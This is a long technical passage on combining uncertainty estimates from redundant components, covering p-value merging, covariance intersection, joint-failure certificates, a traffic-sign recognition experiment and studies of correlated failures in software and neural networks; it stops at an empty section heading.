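A p-value threshold limits how many of the wrong readings a system accepts, whereas an uncertainty estimate u gives the share of readings with that u that are wrong. Suppose the hypothesis is that a sign reading is wrong, and the system accepts a reading if the p-value is 0.05 or less. If 100 of 1,000 readings are wrong, it accepts at most five of those. If it also accepts a fifth of the 900 correct readings, up to five of the 185 accepted readings are wrong, or 2.7%. If 500 of the 1,000 readings were wrong instead, up to 25 of 125 accepted readings would be wrong,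 or 20%. The formulas for p-values therefore do not apply directly to uncertainty estimates, but they show how much weaker a bound becomes without the assumption of independence.

Fisher's method, the counterpart of naive fusion, multiplies the p-values. Vovk and Wang (2012) point out in *Combining p-values via averaging* that it assumes the p-values are independent. Even when they are, the product is not a valid p-value, because multiplying several numbers below one usually gives a small result. Fisher's method corrects for this by calculating how often the product of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would be as low as the one observed. For p-values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the product is 0.001 but the combined p-value is 0.032.

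Multiplying the lowest of n p-values by n gives a valid p-value under any dependence. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it is needed because n tests give n chances of a low value. The highest p-value is valid without correction, because it is at most ε only if every p-value is. But one inconclusive test is enough to make it high.

Vovk and Wang examine averages, which lie between these extremes. Twice the arithmetic mean is always a valid p-value, an older result. To prove it, suppose the hypothesis is true and the mean is at most t in a fraction q of cases. Each p-value must average at least q/2 over those cases, because its average is lowest when they are exactly the cases where it lies between 0 and q. So t is at least q/2, and q is at most 2t. A factor below two would not always give a valid p-value. For example, if two p-values add up to 0.10 whenever either is below 0.10, their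 mean is 0.05 in 10% of cases, and multiplying it by less than two would give a value below 0.10 too often.

The table applies these methods to three sets of p-values. All except Fisher's are valid under any dependence.

| Method | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.001, 0.40, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Lowest × 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Harmonic mean × 2.50 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
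| Geometric mean × 2.52 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Median × 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Highest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The lowest value works best when one test is decisive, and the highest when all the tests agree. Analysts have to choose the method before they see the p-values, because picking the lowest result afterwards would be another uncorrected selection.

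Making a combined test valid under any dependence greatly reduces its sensitivity. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) describes the necessary corrections as often very conservative. According to *Testing with p*-values* (2020), doubling the mean p-value is often less sensitive than Bonferroni's method unless the p-values are very highly correlated.

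Bonferroni's factor does have a use in opportune fusion. Suppose a system uses the output with the lowest u and falls back if that u exceeds a limit t. If every component is calibrated, component i is wrong while reporting uᵢ ≤ t in at most a fraction t of all cases. Summing over n components shows that the system accepts a wrong output in at most a fraction nt of all cases, even though selection favours overconfident estimates. In the earlier example of a camera whose wrapper ignores rain, a system with a limit of 0.10 accepts every reading, and 11.5% of them are wrong, which is more than t but less than the bound of 2t.

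### Merging prediction sets

A component can also report a set of possible answers, such as "50 or 80", and give a larger set when it is less certain. These sets have coverage 1 − α if they contain the true answer in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, combine such sets by keeping every answer that appears in more than half of them.

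If each set has coverage 1 − α, the merged set has coverage at least 1 − 2α under any dependence. The reasoning is the same as for a majority vote on single answers, except that an error now means a set misses the correct answer. For an odd number n of sets, the merged set again misses at most a share 2αn/(n + 1) of the time, which is slightly below 2α.

Suppose five frames of one sign give the sets {50, 80}, {50}, {80}, {50, 80} and {30, 50}, each with 95% coverage. A majority vote keeps 50, which appears in four sets, and 80, which appears in three, but drops 30, which appears in one. The merged set {50, 80} has coverage of at least 91.7%. The union of the five sets, {30, 50, 80}, keeps the 95% guarantee but is larger. Their intersection guarantees only 75%, and here it is empty. A car given the merged set could obey the lower limit, 50, while a single majority answer would not show the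 uncertainty between 50 and 80.

The actual coverage depends heavily on how often the sets miss together. For ten sets with α = 0.05, the merged set misses the true answer in about 0.006% of cases if the misses are independent, 5% if the sets are identical and 10% in the worst case. A designer who needs the original guarantee can build each set with α/2, as *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) does for several inputs that share one true class. Its guarantee also holds for each class separately, not just on average across classes, so it applies to rare signs as well as common ones.

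Gasparin and Ramdas show that processing the sets in random order can make the result smaller without weakening the 1 − 2α guarantee. An answer stays only if, after every step, more than half of the sets processed so far contain it. In the order given above, this leaves {50}, because 80 is in only one of the first two sets. If the third frame came first and the first frame second, the result would be {80}. The guarantee holds on average over all orders, but the speed limit would depend on a random draw, which few safety engineers would want.

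Coverage, like calibration, is an average over cases. Sets with 95% coverage overall may have only 80% in fog, and merging them does not correct that.

### Covariance intersection

Cars and robots also fuse numerical estimates, such as estimates of another vehicle's position. Each estimate comes with a variance, which is its mean squared error. If two estimates have independent errors with variances A and B, the best combination weights each by its inverse variance and has variance P, where P⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹. Engineers call this rule naive fusion when they apply it to estimates whose errors may be correlated.

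Two estimates have correlated errors when they share information. Suppose two cars each measure a pedestrian's position with variance 4, and each combines its measurement with the same roadside camera's estimate, which has variance 1. Each combined estimate has an inverse variance of 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, or a variance of 0.8. If the cars exchange these estimates and fuse them as if they were independent, they count the camera's estimate twice. The inverse variances add up to 2.5, so the stated variance falls to 0.4, but the actual variance is 0.72. If the cars keep exchanging and fusing the results, the stated variance falls to 0.2 and then to 0.1 without any new measurement.

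In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) simulated a car and a truck that track a van and exchange their estimates. Under naive fusion, the stated variance became so small that new measurements had too little influence, and the estimate overshot when the van turned left.

Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed, prevents this by sharing out the weight:

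P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹, with ω between 0 and 1.

The fused position is P(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b), where a and b are the two estimates. Designers usually choose ω to make P as small as possible. In the two-car example, P is 0.8 for every ω, and repeating the exchange leaves it at 0.8.

The formula is equivalent to raising the two variances to A/ω and B/(1 − ω) and then fusing as if the errors were independent. The increase is large enough to cover any correlation. If the fused estimate gives weight k to a and 1 − k to b, and the errors have covariance C, its actual variance is

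k²A + (1 − k)²B + 2k(1 − k)C.

C cannot exceed √(AB), so the last term is at most k²A(1 − ω)/ω + (1 − k)²Bω/(1 − ω). The whole expression is therefore at most k²A/ω + (1 − k)²B/(1 − ω), which equals P for the weights in the formula.

When the quantity being estimated is a single number, the method never improves on the better estimate. Forsling and colleagues combine estimates with variances of 1 and 4, which gives a fused variance of P = 1/(ω + (1 − ω)/4), where ω is the weight on the better estimate. P is 1.6 at ω = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 1 at ω = 1, where the system ignores the worse estimate, much as opportune fusion does. Naive fusion would give 0.8.

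In two dimensions, covariance intersection can combine the strengths of different sensors. Suppose a camera locates a vehicle with variance 1 sideways and 16 in distance, and a radar with variance 16 sideways and 1 in distance. With ω = 0.5, the method gives a variance of 1.88 in both directions. That is twice the naive figure of 0.94, but the total over both directions is 3.8, compared with 17 for either sensor alone. Taking each coordinate from its better sensor gives a variance of 1 in each direction, but if those two errors are fully correlated, the variance along the diagonal is 2, which a covariance matrix that treats them as uncorrelated would understate.

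When the correlation between two estimates is completely unknown, a less cautious formula would sometimes be wrong. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no tighter bound exists in this case, although this need not hold for three or more estimates. In *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) extended the proof to estimates that each cover only part of the quantity, such as two of its three coordinates. Critics usually complain that the method is too cautious. *State Estimation* (2026) calls it pessimistic because it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot exploit any independent information in them. Forsling and colleagues agree that it is far too conservative when the errors are in fact uncorrelated.

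Recent refinements use partial knowledge of how the errors are correlated. Split covariance intersection, which *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) develops further, separates each error into a part known to be independent and a part whose correlation is unknown, and inflates only the second. Suppose two estimates each have variance 1, half of it independent. With equal weights (ω = 0.5), each variance rises to 0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.5, and the fused variance is 0.75. Ordinary covariance intersection gives 1, and naive fusion gives 0.5. Partial knowledge does not always improve the fused estimate. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025) assumes that the estimates share an identical noise component, which gives better bounds on the joint errors, but the fused estimate is no better than the one obtained from the best single bound available without that knowledge.

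Covariance intersection also shares two weaknesses with the simple rules for u. It is safe only if A and B are not too low. P does not depend on whether the estimates agree, so two positions ten metres apart, each with a variance of one square metre, produce the same P as two that coincide.

### Measuring joint failures

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes covariance intersection as achieving consistency by being conservative. Measuring the dependence between components allows a less conservative bound, even without a full model of how they fail.

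Suppose three components each err in 10% of cases. From that alone, a majority vote could be wrong in anywhere from 0% to 15% of cases. Suppose tests also show that each pair fails together in 2% of cases. If a₂ is the probability that exactly two components are wrong and a₃ the probability that all three are, then a₂ + 3a₃ = 0.06, because a triple failure counts in all three pairs. The vote is wrong with probability a₂ + a₃ = 0.06 − 2a₃. Since a₃ is between 0 and 0.02, the vote's error probability is between 2% and 6%. If further tests show that all three fail together in 1% of cases, the vote's error probability is exactly 4%.

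For larger systems, a computer can do the same calculation by linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a sum under linear constraints. A system with m components has 2^m patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities must be non-negative, add up to one and match the measured rates. The program finds the worst distribution that meets these conditions.

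Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose 18,000-task experiment found strongly dependent failures in AI agents, turn this into a certificate that allows for limited test data. They put exact binomial confidence limits around each measured rate, as an uncertainty wrapper does for a leaf, and divide the permitted chance of error among these limits. The program then only has to keep each rate within its limits. If the limits contain the true rates, the true distribution satisfies the program's constraints, so the program's worst case is a valid bound.

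In the small example, if the 2% for each pair comes from 20 joint failures in 1,000 tests, the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 3.3%. A wrong majority requires at least one pair to fail together, so the limit for the vote is the sum of the three pair limits, which is just under 10% instead of 6%.

The certificate concerns the probability that every agent in a chain succeeds, so its figures are not error rates for redundant components. Individual success rates alone often can't guarantee that this probability is above zero. The lower Fréchet limit is zero whenever the average success rate of m components is at most 1 − 1/m, so four agents that each succeed in 75% of cases might never all succeed in the same case.

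Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four agents on 717 tasks, where all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Using the four individual success rates and the six rates at which pairs succeeded together, they certified a lower bound of 24.55% on the joint success rate. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the small number of tasks. If the 14 measured rates were exact, the joint success rate would have to be between 52.7% and 53.4%.

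All four agents had run on every task, so the researchers could have counted joint successes directly. That count gives a lower limit of about 0.50 at 95% confidence, which is better than the certificate. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count when such data exist. The linear program is for systems that nobody has tested as a whole. For example, a carmaker might have one test fleet with cameras and radar, another with cameras and lidar, and a third with radar and lidar. If the fleets drove in similar conditions, their three pairwise failure rates would set an upper limit on the error of a vote among all three sensors, even though no car had carried all three.

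### When a fitted model of dependence is wrong

A common alternative is to estimate the missing joint probabilities with a model. A one-factor Gaussian copula, for example, assumes that each component succeeds or fails according to a hidden score, which is partly shared by all the components and partly its own. Testers choose the strength of the shared part to match the measured rates, then calculate the remaining joint probabilities.

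Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that confidence limits from such a model can become less reliable as the data grow. They constructed an example in which three components each succeed in 60% of cases and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. A Gaussian model with those rates predicts that all three succeed in 39.2% of cases, but the true figure is 33.0%. A redundant system, which fails only when all three components fail, would fail in 26.5% of cases rather than the predicted 20.4%.

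They then simulated tests of different sizes, 200 times each, and counted how often the model's 95% lower limit was at or below the true rate.

| Test cases | Constructed distribution | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The model's prediction was wrong, and more data narrowed the confidence interval around it, so the limit missed the true value more often. The linear program's lower bound was valid in all 1,600 simulations. The researchers chose the least favourable distribution that the individual and pairwise rates permit, so the table does not show how badly such models fit real components. But no test on single components and pairs could have exposed the error. Testers who use a fitted model should check it against measured triple failures.

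### What the certificate assumes

The linear program needs no assumption about dependence between components, but its confidence limits assume that the test cases are independent of one another, so ten frames of one sign count as a single case. The result applies only to the conditions and software versions in the test. The number of patterns also doubles with each added component. Ten components have 1,024 patterns, which is manageable, but 50 have about 10¹⁵.

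Ordinary confidence limits also require testers to fix the number of cases in advance. If they keep testing and stop when the result looks good, they will certify too many bad systems. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this with a running score based on the outcome of the whole system. The score starts at 1, and after each case the testers multiply it by 1 + λ(y − p₀), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the success rate they want to exceed, and λ is a number they set before seeing the outcome. They issue the certificate when the score reaches 20. If the chance of success in each case is at most p₀, whatever happened in earlier cases, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With p₀ = 0.99 and λ = 1, each success multiplies the score by 1.01 and each failure by 0.01, so certification takes about 300 successes in a row.

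This method does not require independent cases, but its condition on the next case is stricter than a limit on the average success rate. Suppose a system always succeeds in clear weather but often fails in fog, and succeeds in 99% of cases over the year. During a long clear spell, its chance of success in the next case is 100%, so testers could certify it as better than 99% before the first fog.

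## A direct comparison on traffic sign recognition

Groß and colleagues tested all three rules and their learned wrapper on the same readings of German traffic signs. No replication appears to have come out by December 2026, so the direct evidence on how the rules compare comes only from this experiment and a few related ones.

### The signs and the simulated weather

The photographs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection that covers 43 kinds of sign. Its training part contains 1,307 series of 29 or 30 frames, each taken as a car approached one sign. The researchers split the series at random into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing, which add up to one fewer than the total.

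The benchmark does not record the weather or the state of the camera, so the researchers added nine defects by computer: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For training, they applied each defect at low, medium and high intensity. For calibration and testing, they drew combinations from 2.7 million settings based on German weather records and street locations. Each calibration and test series appears in 28 settings, cut to ten frames from a random starting point. The test series give 109,760 fused outputs to score.

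A neural network read each frame separately, and a standard uncertainty wrapper gave each reading an upper bound on its uncertainty at 99.9% confidence. A majority vote then combined the readings so far, with ties going to the latest reading. Every rule estimated the uncertainty of the same votes, so differences in their scores come only from the estimates.

The network misread 7.89% of single frames. The vote was wrong in 5.57% of cases on average over the ten positions, and in 3.69% at the tenth. Voting does not account for all of the improvement at the tenth position, because the sign also gets larger as the car approaches. Voting makes no difference before the third frame, because two readings either agree or tie, and a tie is settled in favor of the latest reading.

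The improvement is also far smaller than it would be if errors were independent. The vote over ten frames can be wrong only if at least five of them are misclassified. If each frame were misclassified independently with probability 0.0789, that would happen in about 0.06% of cases. The observed error rate of 3.69% is more than 60 times as high.

### The scores

The first row of the table gives the score without uncertainty fusion, when the system votes on the outputs but reports only the latest frame's u.

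| Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty fusion | 0.0498 | 0.0487 | 0.00112 | 0.000039 |
| Naive | 0.0490 | 0.0434 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Opportune | 0.0481 | 0.0466 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| Worst-case | 0.0588 | 0.0488 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Learned | 0.0356 | 0.0346 | 0.00101 | 0 |

Naive and worst-case fusion are both badly calibrated. Overconfidence accounts for about 99% of naive fusion's unreliability, while almost all of worst-case fusion's comes from uncertainty estimates that are too high. The square root of unreliability gives a typical distance between the estimates and the observed error rates. This distance is 7.5 percentage points for naive fusion and 10 for worst-case fusion, compared with 3.3 for the latest frame's u.

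Worst-case fusion has a worse Brier score than using no uncertainty fusion, and a worse one than much cruder estimates. Giving every vote the overall error rate, u = 0.0557, would score 0.0526, which is the variance. Giving every vote u = 0 would score 0.0557, because each wrong output would add 1 to the sum and each right output would add 0. A system that always reported zero uncertainty would therefore score better than worst-case fusion, although a safety engineer would not prefer it. Groß and colleagues warn against using the score in isolation for a similar reason. Naive fusion scores slightly better than using no uncertainty fusion, even though its overconfidence component is over 140 times as large.

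Opportune fusion has the best Brier score of the three rules. Its overconfidence component is 4.6 times as large as without uncertainty fusion, as expected from a rule that tends to select estimates that are too low. Even so, about 88% of its unreliability is underconfidence. The wrapper's estimates are upper bounds on the error rate of single frames, and from the third frame on, the vote is wrong less often than a single frame.

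The lowest estimate also cannot fall below the lowest value the wrapper gives any single frame. The learned wrapper's lowest value is 0.0072, less than half the standard wrapper's. With the standard wrapper, u therefore never falls below about 0.014 for a single frame, and neither opportune nor worst-case fusion can go lower, however many clear frames agree.

A car that falls back whenever u exceeds 0.01 would do so at every sign under opportune or worst-case fusion. With the learned wrapper, it could use the 65.9% of fused outputs that get u = 0.0072. Those outputs account for less than a tenth of all errors, while about 15% of the remaining outputs are wrong. Naive fusion would let the car accept nearly everything after a few frames, because the product of even four frames with u = 0.30 is 0.0081.

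### What happens as the series grows

The three rules can be written as updates, with uₙ as the estimate for the newest frame:

- Worst-case: highestₙ = max(highestₙ₋₁, uₙ), which can rise but never fall.
- Opportune: lowestₙ = min(lowestₙ₋₁, uₙ), which can fall but never rise.
- Naive: productₙ = productₙ₋₁ × uₙ, which can also only fall.

Actual errors become rarer as the car approaches the sign. *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds the same on this benchmark with a different network, and attributes the extra errors in the first frames to their low resolution and lack of detail. After one poor early frame, later frames can raise the worst-case estimate but not lower it. The estimate therefore moves away from the true error rate, and is highest when the car is closest and its reading is most reliable.

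The effect does not depend on early frames being worse. Suppose each frame has a 10% chance of motion blur, independently of the others, with u = 0.30 for blurred frames and 0.02 for the rest. The table gives the average fused estimate.

| Frames | Highest | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.0000003 |
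| 10 | 0.202 | 0.020 | less than 10⁻¹² |

The tenth frame is no harder to read than the first, but by then there is a 65% chance that at least one frame has been blurred, and the average highest estimate has quadrupled. The lowest estimate quickly settles at the value for a clear frame. The product keeps shrinking and soon falls below any plausible error rate.

If conditions never changed within a series, every frame would have the same u, so the highest, lowest and latest values would be equal. Most defects in the experiment stayed fixed. Conditions change more on a real road, which would probably widen the gap between worst-case and opportune fusion.

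Updates that go in only one direction also make decisions irreversible. Once the highest estimate exceeds the limit, the car cannot accept any reading of that sign, however clear the later frames are. Once the lowest estimate or the product is within the limit, later frames cannot raise it above the limit again, even if they contradict the reading. A sliding window, which drops old frames, would reduce both effects.

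*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sign reader for embedded vehicle hardware that uses such a window. It weights each recent reading by its confidence, then locks the label once the readings have been confident and consistent. The lock is there because readings of a partly hidden sign can alternate between two similar classes for several seconds. Readings of "unknown" cannot replace a locked label, so doubtful frames have little effect after a good one, much as in opportune fusion.

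Errors that persist from frame to frame, which Groß and colleagues blame for naive fusion's overconfidence, are only part of the explanation. At the second frame, the vote always returns the latest reading, so on average it is wrong exactly as often as that reading, whether or not the failures are independent. If both frames have a correct u of 0.10, the vote's uncertainty should also be 0.10, but naive fusion gives 0.01. Opportune fusion has a milder form of the same problem. If a clear frame with u = 0.02 precedes a blurred one with u = 0.30, the system outputs the blurred reading but reports an uncertainty of 0.02.

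### Which features the learned wrapper needs

The learned wrapper has the best score in every column. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt it with different combinations of its four features, always keeping the quality factors of the current frame.

| Features added | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0498 |
| Length of the series | 0.0498 |
| Summed certainty | 0.0457 |
| Number of distinct outputs | 0.0431 |
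| Share of outputs that agree with the vote | 0.0370 |
| Share agreeing and summed certainty | 0.0356 |
| All four | 0.0356 |

The share of agreeing outputs, which none of the three rules uses, achieves 90% of the total improvement by itself and does not depend on the earlier frames' uncertainty estimates. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for checking whether the frames agree, but weaker evidence that this requires a trained model, because it did not test a fixed formula that uses agreement, such as the Bayesian one for independent components.

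Length adds nothing by itself, even though the vote improves along the series. If the vote's error rate fell steadily from 7.5% to 3.7%, knowing the position in the series would improve the Brier score by only about 0.0001. Length does help in combination with one other feature. The researchers expect some of the four features to be redundant, and say that other datasets are needed to find out whether the same ones always matter most.

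The learned wrapper had an advantage over the rules because its builders fitted it to the errors of the majority vote. The rules combined estimates fitted to single frames, and nobody corrected their results afterwards. Even if a perfect correction removed all the unreliability, the rules would still have the scores in the unspecificity column, which are 0.0434 for naive fusion, 0.0466 for opportune fusion and 0.0488 for worst-case fusion. All three are well worse than the learned wrapper's 0.0356.

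However, such a correction would put naive fusion ahead of the other two rules. The product depends on every frame, so it separates reliable series from unreliable ones better than the lowest or highest estimate does, even though its values are far too low. Some of this lead may be an artefact, because a product takes many more distinct values than a minimum. If researchers score small groups of cases separately, chance differences between the groups look like resolution.

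### Related experiments

The closest independent comparison uses the same benchmark, without simulated defects, but combines p-values. In *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2022) gave each possible sign a p-value for how well the image fits it. Signs with high enough p-values form a prediction set. The researchers measured how far the actual rate at which these sets omit the true sign differs, on average, from the stated rate, for stated rates up to 20%. For single frames of a series, the average gap was 0.042.

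| Method | Gap with 2 frames | Gap with 9 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method (product) | 0.086 | 0.208 |
| Lowest × number of frames | 0.090 | 0.216 |
| Highest | 0.014 | 0.065 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Product, with learned correction | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Lowest, with learned correction | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Highest, with learned correction | 0.026 | 0.015 |

The stated error rates go up to 20% and average about 10%, so sets that are only too cautious cannot produce a gap above 0.10. The product's gap is 0.208, so its sets must omit the true sign too often. Taking the highest p-value first reduces the gap and then increases it, which is consistent with correcting the overconfidence of single frames and then becoming too cautious. Both results match those of Groß and colleagues.

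The lowest p-value does much worse than opportune fusion, although multiplying it by the number of frames should make it valid under any dependence between the p-values. That guarantee requires each individual p-value to be valid, and on series they were not. A frame in which the true sign looks unusual also stays in the window and can lead to the true sign being rejected.

For the learned corrections, Boursinos and Koutsoukos combined p-values on separate calibration series and recorded the distribution of the results for the true sign. After this correction, the choice of rule mattered little. They also let the system reject doubtful readings and averaged the error rate among accepted readings over all possible thresholds. This average fell from 0.011 for single frames to 0.003 for nine frames, whether they combined the p-values by sum, product, minimum or maximum.

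Tests on real series confirm that combining frames improves accuracy, and that calibration on single frames does not carry over to the combined prediction. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, tested 30,000 series of 11 frames from several European countries. Averaging one network's class probabilities over a series nearly halved the error rate, from 5.15% to 2.66%. But the reliability part of the Brier score worsened from 0.0069 to 0.0124, far more than the variation between five training runs. They suggest that averaging lowered the network's confidence, as in Rahaman and Thiery's tests. For rare signs, averaging raised accuracy only from 87.42% to 87.70%, which is within the variation between runs.

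Researchers still use multiplication when they need only a label. In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) multiplied class probabilities over bursts of four frames of the same animal. On one dataset, accuracy was 45.2% for single frames, 48.8% with majority voting and 51.4% with multiplication. They skipped rescaling the products to add up to one, because only the order of the classes affects the label. An uncertainty estimate needs the actual values, which naive fusion gets wrong.

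*UNCAP*, the method for cars that exchange information, also uses the minimum. When two cars detect the same object, it assigns the object the lower of their two uncertainties. *UNCAP* argues that this makes joint perception never worse than the better observer's and avoids overconfidence. The traffic-sign results cast some doubt on the claim about overconfidence, although taking the lower of two estimates is less risky than taking the lowest of ten.

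### How far the results carry

Groß and colleagues give no error bars. Their 109,760 test cases come from only 392 signs, and if all readings of a sign were right or wrong together, the standard error of the 5.57% error rate would be 1.2 percentage points. The real uncertainty is smaller, because the simulated weather differs between copies of a sign and because comparing the rules on the same readings cancels some of the noise. The Brier scores of naive fusion, opportune fusion and no uncertainty fusion are still too close to rank firmly, all within 0.0017 of one another. Worst-case fusion scores 0.009 worse than the nearest of these three and the learned wrapper 0.0125 better, so their rankings are more secure.

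The simulated defects are less of a concern for the error rates than for the calibration results. The researchers expect the gains in accuracy to carry over to natural images, and the European series support this. But the learned wrapper's perfect score on overconfidence was measured on test settings drawn the same way as the calibration settings, and all of them lay within the intended area of use.

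The ranking also depends on the inputs being cautious estimates. Upper bounds at 99.9% confidence offset the main weakness of opportune fusion and make worst-case fusion even more cautious. With a neural network's raw confidence scores, which are often too high, opportune fusion would be more overconfident, and worst-case fusion might be the best calibrated of the three rules.

All ten readings came from one camera and one network, which is about the least favourable case for multiplying. We therefore can't tell from naive fusion's poor result here how it would do with a camera and a radar.

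## Whether redundant components fail independently

How well naive fusion would do with a camera and a radar depends on how often both fail on the same input. If two components have error probabilities u₁ and u₂ and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = u₁u₂ + ρ√(u₁(1 − u₁)u₂(1 − u₂)).

The first term is the naive product, and the second is the effect of dependence. If both components have error probability u and one has failed, the other fails with probability u + ρ(1 − u), which is close to ρ when failures are rare. With a correlation of 0.6, each component therefore shares roughly 60% of its failures with the other.

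The last three columns of the table give the true probability of a joint failure as a multiple of the product.

| u of each component | Naive product | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 11 | 60 |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 101 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

If the correlation between two components' failures is ρ = 0.6 and each has u = 0.1, both fail with probability 0.064, while multiplying gives 0.01. At u = 0.0001, both fail with probability 0.00006, while multiplying gives 10⁻⁸. Multiplying therefore underestimates the probability of joint failure by a factor of about 6 in the first case and 6,000 in the second.

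If the first component is much more reliable than the second, their failures can have a low correlation even when the second fails every time the first does. For example, if u₁ = 0.01 and u₂ = 0.10, the correlation cannot exceed 0.30.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this question decades before carmakers did. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment.

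Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output bits was wrong. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

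Eckhardt and Lee showed why separate work does not produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on input x. Because the teams work separately, two programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the naive product, and the variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each program fails on the other 1% with probability 0.1. Each program's error rate is then 0.001, so the product is one in a million. The true rate of joint failure is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times as high, even though neither team influenced the other.

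In this model, the correlation is Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), where p is the average error rate. In Brier score terms, this is the share of the variance that knowing each input's difficulty perfectly would remove. An uncertainty wrapper that fully captured difficulty would therefore remove the correlation, as in the earlier fog example.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B:

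P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be zero or even negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is the best theoretical argument for combining different sensors. Engineers can test for independence by checking whether the same scenes are hard for both.

### Neural networks trained separately

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much different design choices reduce the correlation between neural networks. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Within a pair, they varied whether the networks learned from the same images or from separate halves of the data, whether they had the same architecture, and whether the same method set their starting weights.

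Training the networks on separate images instead of the same ones lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights had almost no effect. Even the pairs that differed in all three respects were far from independent. On letters, each network in such a pair was wrong in about 10.4% of cases, so a correlation of 0.58 implies that both were wrong in 6.5%, six times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

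These correlations cover all images, but naive fusion requires independence only among cases with the same uncertainty. Gottschalk and colleagues tested something close to this by sorting the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most varied pairs on photographs, the correlation was 0.23 in the least certain group and 0.99 in the most certain.

This trend is a problem for naive fusion because errors are most correlated in the groups where the networks are most certain, which is where it multiplies its smallest estimates. A likely reason is that two very confident networks usually give the same answer, so if one is wrong, the other is too. The figure for the most certain group may be imprecise because that group contains few errors, but the correlation declines steadily across all eight groups as certainty falls.

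The researchers also tried to train networks to fail on different images by adding a penalty that grows when one network gives a high probability to the other's wrong answer. On letters, a moderate penalty lowered the correlation between two networks from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. An extreme penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

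The limits were clearer with five networks. Without the penalty, each network was wrong on about 9% of letters, and all five were wrong on about 4%. If the networks had failed independently, all five would have been wrong on fewer than one letter in 100,000. At least three were wrong on about 8% of letters, so a vote that needs three right answers would hardly improve on a single network. With independent networks, that vote would be wrong on only about 0.6%. A strong penalty reduced the average correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the share of letters that at least three networks read correctly fell from 92% to 64%.

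Giving the networks different inputs made their failures more independent than training them differently did. In the last experiment, each of five networks saw three-dimensional models of handwritten digits from its own angle, as a rough stand-in for separate sensors. The average correlation was 0.24 without any penalty. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of digits, which is about 30 times the product of their error rates. Gottschalk and colleagues note that these results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than five views of one digit.

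### Camera and lidar on real roads

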